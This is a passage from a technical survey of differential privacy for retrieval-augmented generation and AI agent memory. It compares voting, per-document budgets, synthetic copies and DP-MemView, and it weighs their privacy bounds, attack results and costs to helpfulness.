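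Using some of the privacy budget on every word exhausts it quickly. When Koga and colleagues asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, the private system ran out of budget after "The Great Gatsby is a", just before "novel". They improved it by having another copy of the model propose each word without seeing any documents. If a noisy test indicates that about half the voters agree with that copy, the system accepts its word without using any budget. It uses the budget only when the documents would change the answer. With ε = 10 per answer, this raised one small model's best accuracy on trivia questions from 49 to 57 per cent.

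The improved system mostly needed an ε of at least 10 per answer to beat the same model without documents. The trivia tests also left out questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents, because the method would probably fail on them. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an alternative that needs a smaller ε. The model drafts one reply per document, the software privately selects words that appear in many drafts, and the model writes the final answer from those keywords alone. According to Zhang, this begins to help at an ε of about 2 per answer.

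In both systems, the stated ε applies to a single answer. A hundred answers at ε = 10 give a total bound of 1,000, and Zhang calculates that even the best general accounting would lower that total by less than 0.001.

### A budget for each document

That total assumes that every document could affect every answer, but most documents are irrelevant to most questions, as a clinic's notes on a broken ankle are to a question about migraine. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) takes advantage of this with a privacy filter that keeps a separate running total for each record and stops using a record before its total exceeds its budget. The guarantee holds even if the querier chooses each question after reading the earlier answers.

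Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, applied such filters to retrieval. The simpler of their two methods, MURAG, works as follows:

- Each document starts with a budget of M × ε_q, where ε_q is the privacy cost of one answer and M is the number of answers the document may contribute to.
- When a question arrives, the software sets aside documents that have less than ε_q left. It then selects every remaining document whose relevance score is above a fixed threshold.
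- It deducts ε_q from the budget of each selected document.
- The voting method writes an answer from the most relevant of the selected documents.

No document's total privacy loss can exceed M × ε_q, however many questions people ask. This limit requires a fixed threshold. Whether a document passes the threshold depends only on its own score and remaining budget, so a document below it can't affect the answer, and the software can safely deduct nothing from that document's budget. If the software instead deducted only from the budgets of the 50 most relevant documents, adding one document could push another out of the top 50 and change how much the software deducted from the displaced document's budget.

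The drawback is that the software deducts from the privacy budget of every document above the threshold, even if 500 pass and the answer uses only 50. The second method, MURAG-ADA, uses part of the budget to find a suitable threshold for each question. It works down from the highest scores, adding up noisy counts of documents until the total is about the number it needs.

In both methods, the remaining budgets must stay hidden from queriers. The budgets show which documents matched earlier questions, and those matches depend on what the documents contain.

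Wu and colleagues tested both methods with M = 1, so each document could contribute to only one answer. They used three small models and 100 questions from each of two standard question sets. With a total ε of 10, both methods beat the same models without documents in most cases. Running the voting method separately on every question needed a total ε above 1,000 to do as well. On 100 medical questions, with a memory of about 200,000 patient-doctor exchanges, MURAG again beat the model without documents at ε = 10.

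Drawing a random sample of the documents for each question is a standard way to make a privacy budget last longer, but in tests it did worse than using no documents. If 50 documents are relevant and the software samples one in ten, only about five of them count in the vote.

The methods performed worse on 400 questions that came in linked groups about the same people and places. Only 17.6 per cent of the documents that MURAG retrieved for these questions were among the 50 most relevant, compared with 72 to 79 per cent for the unrelated questions. MURAG-ADA reached 40.7 per cent. Replacing its noisy threshold with an exact one raised this only to 43.5 per cent, so the main problem was probably that earlier questions had used up the relevant documents. Allowing each document to be used five times improved both retrieval and answers but multiplied the total ε by five.

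Wu and colleagues then tested the systems on the medical data with a membership inference attack from *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). The attacker asks 30 questions that the target document would answer, and treats a high share of correct replies as a sign that the store contains the document. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random stored document higher than a random absent one. Guessing gives 0.5. The attack's AUC was about 0.6 against the unprotected system and about 0.5 against both private methods at ε = 10.

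### One synthetic copy

A developer can avoid charging for questions altogether by making a private copy of the store in advance. Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, call their version DP-SynRAG. It builds the copy in four steps:

- A language model picks ten keywords from each document. The software counts them, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most common keywords, 500 in most of the tests.
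- Documents that contain the same keyword form a cluster, and each document can join at most five clusters. A further noisy step removes documents that don't resemble the rest of their cluster.
- The model rephrases all the documents in a cluster at once. For each word, the software limits how much any one document can influence the choice, adds up the scores that the model gives to possible next words, and draws a word at random according to the totals. This produces one synthetic text per cluster.
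- The model discards synthetic texts that contain nothing useful for the task.

The agent then answers questions from the synthetic texts and never reads the originals. Its answers are post-processing, so they add no privacy loss, no matter how many it gives.

Mori and colleagues tested DP-SynRAG on 8,000 artificial medical records covering 100 invented diseases, which the models couldn't have learned about elsewhere. With a total ε of 10, three small models named the right disease 61 to 67 per cent of the time. They scored 85 to 87 per cent with the original records and zero without any. Two earlier methods for writing private synthetic text also scored zero, because they preserved the general character of the records but lost the disease names. A system by Nicolas Grislain that adds noise to each answer scored 49 to 67 per cent, but it used an ε of 10 for each question, or about 10,000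 for the whole test.

Accuracy depended heavily on how many records mentioned a disease. With one model, accuracy was 79 per cent for diseases in more than 150 records, 26 per cent for those in 30 to 60, and less than 1 per cent for those in 30 or fewer. Small clusters often produced gibberish. Mori and colleagues consider poor results for rare diseases unavoidable, since a system that reliably answered questions about a rare disease would reveal that the store held the record of a patient who had it.

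This is a serious limitation for a workplace agent, because many of its most useful notes, such as who is handling a contract or when a colleague is on leave, come from a single source. Neither voting nor a synthetic copy can reliably pass on such facts.

The test also set δ, the allowed rate of rare failures, too high. It was 0.001, but it should be far below 0.000125, which is one divided by the number of records.

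Updates are another difficulty. Making the copy took about 41 minutes on one graphics processor, and the software can save time by rebuilding only the clusters that have changed. But a document's privacy loss grows each time the software reads it again to make a new text. If an organisation rebuilt the whole copy every week at ε = 10, the general bound on its privacy loss for a document that stayed in the store all year would be 520. An agent's memory changes with almost every conversation, so its developers would have to choose between an outdated copy and a weaker guarantee.

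### What a reported ε leaves out

All three designs can have a reported ε of 10, but the number means something different in each. Zhang, who also co-wrote the voting paper and *Private-RAG*, argues that a reported ε is meaningful only if we also know what unit it protects, how many answers it covers, and what the querier can see.

The table applies Zhang's general rules to the first two, assuming that Private-RAG uses each document once and DP-SynRAG makes only one copy.

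| Design, each reporting ε = 10 | One document, one answer | One document, 100 answers | A patient with 20 documents, 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on each answer | 10 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Private-RAG | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| DP-SynRAG | 10 | 10 | about 1,040 |

The last figure for DP-SynRAG is high because one term in its accounting grows with the square of the number of documents. These figures are upper limits, and a closer analysis of a particular system might show that a patient's real loss is much lower. But a limit of 200 is already too high to guarantee any practical protection. Koga and colleagues assume that each document comes from a different person, which may not be true of real clinical records. Zhang notes that tests on the medical data treat each conversation as one document, and that the number of conversations per patient is not reported.

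The querier's access matters even more, because routinely showing source documents voids the guarantee at any value of ε. Yet *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) describes search services for businesses that return matching records with a relevance score for each. Even the scores can help an attacker tell whether a record is in the store. *ScoreShield* adds noise to them, but this also uses some of the privacy budget.

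An agent like Claude Tag, which will list its saved notes for anyone in the channel, can't offer those people this kind of guarantee. DP-SynRAG can safely show its synthetic texts, but they are poor evidence for an answer because readers can't trace them to a real document.

### Using up the budget

A limit on each document's use protects its contents by eventually making it unavailable. Zhang calculates how soon this happens if one use retires a document and each question needs it with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the document is still available after t questions is

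(1 − p)^t.

The most useful documents disappear first. A document needed by 1 per cent of questions has an even chance of surviving about seventy questions, while one needed by 25 per cent is more likely than not to be gone after three. If a clinic's staff asked 200 questions a day, a document needed by 1 per cent of them would have a 13 per cent chance of lasting the day.

An average score over a whole test can hide this decline, because it combines answers from before and after the best documents ran out. Zhang suggests plotting answer quality against position in the sequence. Wu and colleagues point out that if someone keeps asking the same question, only the first answer may be good. They propose letting the system reuse its earlier answers as documents, which causes no further privacy loss. This would help with repeated questions, but not with a new question that needs other details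 from the same documents.

A hostile querier could use up the budget on purpose. When each document has only one use, a single question retires every document above MURAG's threshold, including those that the answer doesn't use. An attacker who asked about each of the organisation's main topics could soon leave colleagues with little more than the model's general knowledge. Each question would look ordinary, and the attacker wouldn't need to learn any secrets. The privacy guarantee would still hold, but restoring the documents would require giving them more budget, which would weaken that guarantee. DP-SynRAG isn't vulnerable to this attack because questions don't use up its budget.

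In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in a proposed web standard for measuring advertising. Under that standard, each person's browser limits how much advertisers can learn from its records, with one budget for each website and a shared limit across all of them. A malicious site could redirect a visitor through a series of domains the attacker owns, each using up its own budget. In one of their examples, each site has a budget of 0.5 and the shared limit is 4, so eight domains could exhaust the shared limit in a single visit. Honest advertisers would then get no useful data from that browser until the next period.

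Replacing the shared limit with a separate budget for each querier would stop this attack, but Tholoniat and colleagues proved that separate budgets don't guarantee privacy. Queriers can combine their answers, and information can pass between them even if they don't cooperate. Suppose an agent tells Alice something from Carol's notes, Alice acts on it, and the agent records what she did. Bob can then learn about Carol from the new record without it counting against his budget for Carol's notes.

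Adding a shared limit to separate budgets creates another leak. If several people ask follow-up questions only when the first answer is high, a high answer makes the shared limit more likely to run out. Someone else could then infer the answer from whether the system accepts their question, much as a querier can learn from an auditor's refusals.

One solution is a shared privacy budget with quotas that stop any one party from using it up. The quotas tie budget use to user actions, and a single click can bring in only two or three new domains. The draft standard has adopted this design. Counting requests works less well, because many honest requests use none of the budget and a patient attacker can stay under the limit.

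Quotas might work better inside an organisation, where creating a fake employee account is harder than registering a domain. But the budget must be large enough to share. For 50 colleagues to use each document once, M would have to be 50, and at ε = 10 per answer, the total bound for each document would be 500. Keeping the total at 10 would leave only 0.2 per answer, far below the level at which Koga and colleagues found that voting helped.

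Someone who controls the server could also tamper with the record of how much privacy budget has been used, for example by restoring an old copy in which the budget is still full. *Elephants Do Not Forget* (2024) examines budgets kept on untrusted servers. It reports that existing implementations were vulnerable to attacks on the budget, and shows how an attacker could then reconstruct the statistics the noise was meant to protect.

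### Attacks that fail at ε = 10

Zhang reports AUCs of 0.45 to 0.53, close to guessing, across the membership inference tests of voting and Private-RAG at ε = 10. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that ε = 10 is a strong guarantee. The guarantee allows an AUC of up to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.99995 at ε = 10 and 0.73 at ε = 1.

The low scores therefore show only how these systems responded to particular attacks on particular documents. They may be low because one document rarely decides the outcome when dozens vote on each word, so the actual privacy loss may be far below the limit. But the same attacks scored only 0.61 to 0.66 against unprotected systems, so the protection had little to prevent. A stronger attack might distinguish stored documents from absent ones where these failed.

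The comparison has other weaknesses. Both tests took the absent documents from a different population than the stored ones, so an attack might tell them apart by subject or style without detecting membership. The number of questions also matters, because Private-RAG's ε of 10 covers all 30 questions in the attack that Wu and colleagues used, while a system that uses an ε of 10 for each answer would have a bound of 300 over 30 questions.

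Mori and colleagues ran a more demanding test on their medical records. They asked 100 questions of the form "Who is the patient diagnosed with this disease?" and counted the replies that contained the full name of a patient in the records. Unprotected systems revealed 81 to 90 names, while DP-SynRAG revealed about one on average. This is much better evidence of protection, because the attack worked on the unprotected systems. However, the test counts only full names, so it would miss a reply that described a patient closely enough for a colleague to recognise them.

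## A differentially private interface to one person's memory

Voting and synthetic copies hide each document among others that support the same answer. A personal agent can't do this, because every record in its memory concerns one user and many facts have a single source. DP-MemView, which Kim and colleagues designed for this case, therefore passes no records to the model that writes the replies. Trusted software, called the interface, reads the memories, picks a short pre-written instruction partly at random, and gives the model only that instruction and the conversation so far.

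A view is an instruction that tells the model how to answer without stating anything about the user. One view might ask for advice that takes blood sugar into account, and another for suggestions that suit a strict budget. The list of views is public and the same for everyone, and it always includes a generic view that ignores the user's memories. Since the model has no other source of private information, its replies can't reveal more about the store than the choice of views does.

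This design suits advice better than recall, since a private choice among 365 views, one for each possible appointment date, would usually be wrong.

### Records, slots and protected attributes

The interface treats the store as a numbered list of positions, each assigned to a slot such as health, food, finance, work or schedule. For every protected attribute, a policy lists the positions whose contents might imply it, alone or together. In an example from Kim and colleagues, positions 1, 2 and 3 may reveal type 2 diabetes, and positions 3, 4 and 5 may reveal debt. Position 3 belongs to both groups, as a note about buying insulin on a credit card would.

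Two stores are adjacent with respect to diabetes if they have the same layout and differ only in positions 1 to 3. For example, one store might hold a diagnosis, a prescription and the insulin note in those positions, while the other holds ordinary notes of the same kinds.

When a request arrives, the interface decides which slots are relevant and which positions to read based on the request, the layout and what it has already released, never on the contents of the memories. For example, a request for an affordable dinner activates the food and finance slots. For food, the interface reads positions 2 and 3, which belong to the diabetes and debt groups, so the choice of a food view could reveal something about either attribute.

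### Choosing a view at random

The interface gives each view a score between 0 and 1 for how well it suits the request and the records. It can't simply choose the highest score, because the best view for someone with diabetes may never be the best for someone without it, and that view would then give away the diagnosis. Instead, it uses the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. The probability of choosing view v is

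Pr[v] = e^(ε·u(v)/(2Δ)) / Σ_w e^(ε·u(w)/(2Δ)),

where u(v) is the view's score, the sum runs over all views w in the list, and ε is the privacy cost of the choice. The sensitivity, Δ, is the most that any view's score can change between adjacent stores. The voting method for shared memories used the same rule, with votes as scores and a sensitivity of 1.

In the experiments, a score was the sum of relevance to the request (up to 0.4), fit with the memories (up to 0.4), and how well the memories justified specific advice (up to 0.2). Relevance doesn't depend on the memories, so changing them can change a score by at most 0.6.

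Suppose ε is 2/3 and the list has two views. For a user with diabetes, blood-sugar-conscious advice scores 0.8 and ordinary meal advice scores 0.2. The formula multiplies each score by (2/3)/(2 × 0.6), or about 0.56, which gives weights of e^0.44 = 1.56 and e^0.11 = 1.12. The interface therefore chooses blood-sugar-conscious advice with probability 1.56/2.68, or 58 per cent. If the scores are reversed for a user without diabetes, the interface chooses it 42 per cent of the time. Seeing this advice once therefore multiplies an observer's odds that the user has diabetes by about 1.4.

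An ε of 2/3 would permit a factor of 1.95. Smith and Ullman (2021) explain in *Lecture 5* why the formula is so cautious. Changing the records can alter both a view's own weight and the total of all the weights by a factor of up to e^(ε/2) each, and the 2 in the formula allows for both changes. In the two-view example, the scores only swap places, so the total stays the same and the choice uses half of the allowed ε. In this case, a formula without the 2 would still be private and would choose the better view 66 per cent of the time.

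Smith and Ullman also prove that, with d options, the chosen option's score falls more than 2Δ(ln d + t)/ε below the best score with probability at most e^−t. They apply this to a vote on a name for a course mascot, where each person changes a name's score by at most 1. With 100 names and ε = 0.5, the mechanism picks a name within about 37 votes of the winner at least 99 per cent of the time, which is useful if hundreds of people vote.

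For DP-MemView with two views and ε = 2/3, the same formula gives a shortfall of at least 1.25, which exceeds the full range of scores, so it guarantees nothing about quality. The records behind a single attribute can account for most of a view's score, and an interface that reliably chose the view matching those records would reveal them. The choice becomes less reliable as the list of views grows. If one of five views scores 0.6 higher than the other four, the interface picks it 26 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if it chose at random.

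### Ledgers, caps and the generic fallback

For each protected attribute, the interface keeps a running total of privacy loss and caps it. Before it chooses a view, it finds every attribute whose group overlaps with the positions it is about to read. If adding ε would keep all of those attributes' totals within their caps, it makes the choice and adds ε to each total. Otherwise, it uses the generic view, which adds no privacy loss, and leaves the totals unchanged.

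In the affordable-dinner example, the food choice would exceed a cap, so the interface returns the generic food view. Because the finance choice is still within its limit, the interface picks the strict-budget view and records the privacy loss in the debt ledger. The model then suggests a cheap dinner without adapting it to the user's health.

An application may notice when the advice becomes generic, but it learns nothing about the diagnosis from the change. The interface records a privacy loss in the diabetes ledger whenever it reads those positions, whatever they contain, so a user without diabetes would reach the cap after the same requests and releases. The fallback is therefore simulatable, and the interface could announce that the budget has run out.

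Some private systems can't safely announce that their budget has run out. *Cookie Monster* (2024) describes a budget kept in the browser for measuring whether adverts lead to purchases. The browser deducts from a period's budget only if the user saw a relevant advert in that period, so announcing that the budget had run out would reveal something about the user. Instead, the browser sends a report with empty values, as it does when it finds no relevant advert.

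Kim and colleagues tested two ways of dividing the cap. The online mode splits it into K equal parts and uses one for each choice until none remain. With a cap of 2 and K = 3, the interface can make only three choices, each with an ε of 2/3. The preallocated mode divides the cap by the expected number of choices. With the same cap and eight expected choices, each would have an ε of 0.25, and the interface would pick the better view in the two-view example only 53 per cent of the time.

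The ledgers add up the privacy losses. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) shows that a system can't safely apply the standard formula for a lower total to a running ledger when earlier results influence later losses, and gives a corrected rule with a somewhat weaker bound. DP-MemView would gain little from that rule because it has only three choices, each with a privacy loss of 2/3.

### The theorem and its six conditions

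Under the main theorem, if two stores are adjacent with respect to a protected attribute a with cap B_a, no set of possible transcripts is more than e^(B_a) times as likely under one store as under the other. This is differential privacy with δ = 0, so there is no allowance for rare failures. The theorem holds for any number of requests, even if the application chooses each one after reading the earlier replies and can see the chosen views. With a cap of 2, the whole conversation can multiply the odds that the person has diabetes by at most 7.4.

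The theorem requires six conditions:

1. The list of views is the same for adjacent stores. If a view existed only for people with diabetes, seeing it once would prove the diagnosis.
2. The interface charges every attribute whose records it reads.
3. It chooses each view with the exponential mechanism, or by a rule that gives the same probabilities for adjacent stores. The memories and scores never leave the interface.
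4. The slots, the order in which it handles them, the positions it reads and the costs depend only on public information and earlier releases.
5. It checks the caps before every choice, and there is no way around the check.
6. Once the views and the public history are fixed, the reply and every other signal the application can observe are independent of the memories.

The proof compares the probability of one complete transcript, including the views, under two adjacent stores. At each point in the transcript, the interface has released the same things under both stores, so it reads the same positions, applies the same costs and has the same amounts in its ledgers. The probabilities of the application's requests, the fallbacks and the model's replies are also the same under both stores, so they cancel.

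Only the random choices of views can have different probabilities under the two stores. Those made without reading the diabetes records have the same probabilities under both. Each choice that involves reading them can change the ratio of the transcript's probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, and the interface added that ε to the diabetes ledger. Multiplying these factors gives at most e raised to the ledger's total, and that total never exceeds the cap. Adding up the probabilities extends the bound to any set of transcripts. The bound also holds for an application that sees only the replies, because hiding the views can't weaken the guarantee.

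A second result covers stores that differ in several attributes. If the differences fall within the diabetes and debt groups, the two caps add up to 4, and the odds between the stores can change by a factor of up to 55. For four attributes, the total is 8 and the factor is almost 3,000. If the stores differ in a record outside every protected group, the theorem gives no bound.

*Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) studies per-attribute protection in ordinary databases. It shows that a small ε for each attribute is sometimes achievable when a small ε for the whole person is not, and recommends reporting both. For a DP-MemView store with four protected attributes, ε would be 2 for each attribute and 8 for the whole person.

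### Tests on matched stores

To test privacy, Kim and colleagues needed pairs of users who were identical except for one protected attribute. No public collection contains such pairs, so they wrote 320 pairs with the help of a language model. Each user's memory store had 28 memories in six slots, and the stores in a pair differed in four to six of them. The protected attributes were type 2 diabetes, pregnancy, severe debt and recent job loss. They built another 80 pairs from public dialogues and medical questions, and removed only the signs of the attribute from the second store in each pair.

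Both stores in a pair received the same 16 requests, none of which named the protected attribute. Eight called for advice that the attribute could affect, four concerned the same subject but not the attribute, and four concerned other subjects. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B wrote the replies. The test was whether a classifier could identify, from the text of all 16 replies, which of the two stores they came from.

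A second language model scored how well the replies used the memories. Wanted personalisation measures how fully the replies to the user with the attribute included the tailored advice their memories called for. Unwanted personalisation measures how much advice tailored to that attribute went to the matched user without it. The table gives the results for Qwen on the synthetic pairs, with a cap of 2. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing.

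| What the model received | Classifier's AUC | Wanted personalisation | Unwanted personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic view only | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.044 |
| Raw memories | 0.842 | 0.521 | 0.136 |
| Memories with protected items masked | 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.109 |
| Memories chosen for the type of task | 0.832 | 0.524 | 0.129 |
| Raw memories, with the reply filtered | 0.793 | 0.517 | 0.136 |
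| DP-MemView, online (K = 3) | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.119 |
| DP-MemView, preallocated | 0.476 | 0.559 | 0.175 |

The masking method adapts MemPrivacy, and the method of choosing memories by task adapts AirGapAgent. Masking scored exactly 0.5 by design, because it replaced the only memories that differed between the stores with the same placeholders. The reply filter deleted explicit mentions of the attribute, but the classifier could still usually tell the stores apart.

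The privacy results were similar on the other two models. Raw memories gave an AUC of 0.942 on Llama and 0.925 on Gemma, while the online mode gave 0.535 and 0.490. On the pairs built from public text, the online mode scored 0.535 to 0.563, compared with 0.680 to 0.730 for raw memories. At a threshold with a 5 per cent false alarm rate on the synthetic pairs, the classifier found 10 to 11 per cent of the public-text users who had the attribute, about twice as many as guessing would, so some signal may remain.

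The theorem alone doesn't guarantee scores this low, because a cap of 2 allows an AUC of up to 0.88, which is higher than the classifier achieved on Qwen with raw memories. The classifier may also have missed information in the replies. If all three choices were like the two-view example, someone who saw the views directly could reach an AUC of about 0.65. A better classifier might get closer to that figure using the replies, but no classifier could exceed 0.88 under the theorem's conditions.

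These models are small and old, but newer models leak in the same way. *InferPriv* had assistants reply to routine requests from outsiders, such as a travel coordinator booking a hotel, and asked another model to guess a sensitive fact about the user from each reply. A reply might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. When prompted to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But in 16 to 25 per cent of cases, after correcting for guesses that would have been right anyway, the other model guessed the fact within three attempts from at least one of five sampled replies.

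### What happens without the safeguards

Kim and colleagues then removed one safeguard at a time, again on Qwen with a cap of 2.

| Change to the interface | Actual bound on ε | Classifier's AUC | Wanted personalisation | Unwanted personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.119 |
| Charge only one of the affected attributes | 4 | 0.554 | 0.565 | 0.160 |
| Always choose the best view | None | 0.754 | 0.597 | 0.047 |
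| Remove the cap | 5.33 | 0.599 | 0.583 | 0.161 |

Recording the privacy loss for only one attribute is the easiest of these mistakes to overlook, because the ledger shows 2 when the actual loss is 4. Without a cap, the interface made all eight relevant choices with a privacy loss of 2/3 each, for a total of 5.33.

When the interface always chose the best view, it still kept its ledgers and switched to the generic view at the cap. But the ledgers no longer measured privacy loss, because a deterministic choice that depends on the memories has no finite ε. In another test, the interface also exposed its highest internal score, and that number alone identified the store with an AUC of 0.976. A developer could easily expose such a score in a debugging log.

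The tests activated only one slot per request, so they didn't check whether the order in which the interface handles several slots could leak information. The theorem covers requests that activate several slots only if the order doesn't depend on the memories.

### Whether the memories improved the advice

Kim and colleagues conclude that DP-MemView preserves useful personalisation. On Qwen, the online mode raised wanted personalisation from 0.426 with the generic view to 0.506, but unwanted personalisation rose almost as much, from 0.044 to 0.119. Advice meant for people with diabetes became more common both for the user who has it and for the matched user who doesn't.

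Subtracting one score from the other, which the paper doesn't do, gives a measure of how well the advice distinguished between the two users. The measure is rough because the judge used a different checklist for each score. The difference was 0.382 with the generic view, 0.387 in the online mode and 0.384 in the preallocated mode. On the synthetic pairs, the online mode raised the difference by 0.014 on Llama and 0.040 on Gemma. On the public-text pairs, the increases ranged from 0.026 to 0.068. The memories therefore seem to have helped a little in some settings and hardly at all on Qwen's synthetic pairs.

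Near-random choices would produce this pattern. An interface that picks blood-sugar-conscious advice 58 per cent of the time for one user and 42 per cent for the other gives both much more of it than the generic view would. The budget tests on Qwen support this explanation. Raising the cap from 1 to 4 made each choice more accurate but barely changed wanted personalisation (0.508 to 0.513) or unwanted personalisation (0.115 to 0.113). Allowing four choices instead of two at the same cap raised wanted personalisation from 0.487 to 0.527 and unwanted personalisation from 0.088 to 0.129. The scores depended more on how often the model received a specific view than on whether that view suited the user.

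The comparison doesn't include an interface that picks views at random without reading the memories, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the memories. The version that always chose the best view gives some idea of how much the randomness reduces the gain. Its difference was 0.550, even though the cap still limited it to three choices. Views can evidently provide useful personalisation, but on Qwen the randomness required for privacy removed nearly all of it.

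The judge also rated the replies for overall quality, including relevance and correctness. On Qwen, the online mode and the generic view both scored 0.877, and raw memories scored 0.775. DP-MemView clearly beat raw memories on this measure, but so did an agent with no memory. The small models probably handled the raw text badly, and a more capable model might use it better.

### Assumptions about the store

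The guarantee depends on each group being complete. If the policy leaves a note out of the diabetes group, the theorem doesn't limit what that note reveals about diabetes. In the tests, the researchers knew which memories mattered because they had added them. In a real store, a person or a model would have to judge every note, including those that are revealing only when combined with others.

Larger groups are safer, but their budgets run out sooner. If a cautious developer puts every note about food, shopping and appointments in the diabetes group, almost any request will use up its budget. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) describes a similar dilemma for databases whose records are related. A privacy definition may fail against a realistic attacker if it covers too few possible relationships, but it can't permit useful answers if it covers all of them.

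Retrieval is a more immediate obstacle because the theorem doesn't cover systems like Mem0, which choose records by their content. DP-MemView instead reads records from fixed positions, which was practical with 28 labelled memories but would be difficult with years of unsorted notes. A developer could make the search private, but would have to count the resulting privacy loss against every affected attribute.

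The theorem also assumes that adjacent stores have the same number of memories in the same slots. Real stores don't stay matched like this. For example, someone newly diagnosed with diabetes will probably add several health notes. If the number of notes affects which positions the interface reads, the layout can reveal the diagnosis.

New records can also depend on earlier replies. In the simulations in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, users often confirmed personal details that the agent brought up, so those details were recorded again. DP-MemView's model can't repeat details it never receives, but a low-sugar suggestion could still prompt the user to mention a diagnosis. The theorem compares two fixed stores and doesn't model this. Tholoniat and colleagues showed that a budget shared by all queriers remains valid in browsers when new data depend on earlier answers, so a similar extension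 may be possible here.

Several applications would also need to share one set of ledgers, so if the budget for diabetes allowed three choices, any one application could use it up with three ordinary requests about food.

The user has to trust the interface, which reads everything. DP-MemView protects against the application and keeps the memories from the model that writes the replies, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in the interface or an attacker who controls it. The developer also has to make sure that nothing else observable, including the interface's response time, depends on the memories.

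### When the cap runs out

The cap applies to the whole interaction, however long it lasts. A meal planner that asks for one recipe a day would use up its three choices in three days and receive the generic food view from then on. Raising the cap to 8 and dividing it into 30 choices would cover a month, but each choice would have an ε of about 0.27, so the interface would pick the better of two views only 53 per cent of the time.

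Renewing the budget restores the personalisation but weakens the guarantee, because the diagnosis stays the same and the application can combine evidence from every month. With a fresh cap of 2 each month, the total after a year is 24, which allows the odds of diabetes to change by a factor of up to about 26 billion.

Apple's first large deployment of differential privacy had this weakness. Macs and iPhones added noise to records, such as which emojis a user typed, before sending them to Apple. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the budget rules by inspecting the software. Each record had an ε of 1 or 2, but the rules permitted a total of up to 16 a day across four kinds of data. The software renewed the budget every day and carried over any unused part, so the permitted total after a year was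 5,840. One of the four kinds didn't appear to be active on Macs yet, so the practical maximum there was 6 a day, or 2,190 a year. Tang and colleagues also found that a test version of the next iPhone system permitted at least 29 more per day.

Renewing a privacy budget is easier to justify when each budget protects different data. The web standard for measuring advertising divides a browser's records into periods, such as weeks, and gives each period its own budget. The adverts a user saw this week are separate records from those they saw last week, but a chronic illness is the same fact in both weeks.

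Another option is to use the whole cap of 2 on a single choice and repeat that choice for every later food request, which adds no privacy loss. At this ε, the best private method would pick the better of two views 88 per cent of the time, but DP-MemView's more cautious formula would do so only 73 per cent. With that formula, 27 per cent of users would get the wrong kind of advice for as long as they used the application.

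## What protection costs in helpfulness

Choosing the wrong view gives some users months of unsuitable advice and doesn't affect the others, although all of them get the same privacy guarantee. Other defences also reduce helpfulness more for some users than for others. An average helpfulness score can't show this, because it combines refused questions, bland recipes and forgotten allergies in one number.

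### Four costs and who bears them

Refusals mainly affect people with an honest reason to ask. If a new doctor asks which medicines a user takes and the agent refuses to say, the doctor has to wait and the user has to remember the list. An attacker who gets the same refusal can try another question.

Users who get generic answers have to spend time explaining their situation again, and these answers are worst for people whose needs are unusual. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who use assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Participants usually disclosed their disability by stating a need rather than a diagnosis, and memory spared them from doing so repeatedly. An agent that can't use the fact that someone is unable to climb stairs may recommend a restaurant that suits most people but not them.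 Participants also said that details about their disability turned up where they didn't belong.

An agent that lacks a fact may guess it. In simulations in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, agents without memory assumed something about the user without evidence in 10.9 per cent of their replies, compared with 7.1 per cent for agents with memory. A wrong guess can also attribute a sensitive fact to someone it doesn't apply to. In one condition, a filter kept simulated users from stating personal attributes, and some declined to discuss their health insurance. For users who had insurance, the agent's next guess was right 71 per cent of the time after a refusal and 90 per cent of the time otherwise. The simulated users chose when to refuse, so the refusal may not explain the whole difference.

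Of the four ways protection reduces helpfulness, leaving out a fact is the most dangerous, because the reply can look complete, whereas a refusal would show the user that something was missing. A user who told the agent about a nut allergy a year ago may assume that every recipe takes it into account. If a privacy rule keeps that record out of the prompt, neither the user nor a child or guest with the same allergy gets a warning. The same could happen with the record of a medicine that interacts badly with a new one.

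Pulipaka and colleagues' benchmark includes 100 questions that call for a stored fact. When the software passed on only memories above a 60 per cent similarity threshold, the average failure rate on these questions rose from 20 to 97 per cent. The researchers sorted the questions by difficulty, not by how much harm a mistake would do, so the results don't show how often a model would overlook an allergy. But even a low failure rate adds up over repeated requests. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed on 2 per cent of the questions when it had all the memories. If a model overlooked an allergy that often, independently each time, someone who asked for a recipe every day would have a 45 per cent chance of getting at least one that ignored it within a month.

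Rules about what to store can cause the same loss. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for memory systems, includes user instructions such as "Do not retain the user's health information". When a language model enforced these instructions by screening each new fact, the memory system could recall at most 16 per cent of the prohibited facts, but it also lost about 16 per cent of the facts the user allowed.

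### Appropriate flow as the goal

Whether a given loss of helpfulness is justified depends on what privacy is meant to achieve. Under contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, the goal is for information to flow appropriately, not to stay secret. Taheri and colleagues explain that the norms of a context depend on the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the condition under which the information moves, called the transmission principle.

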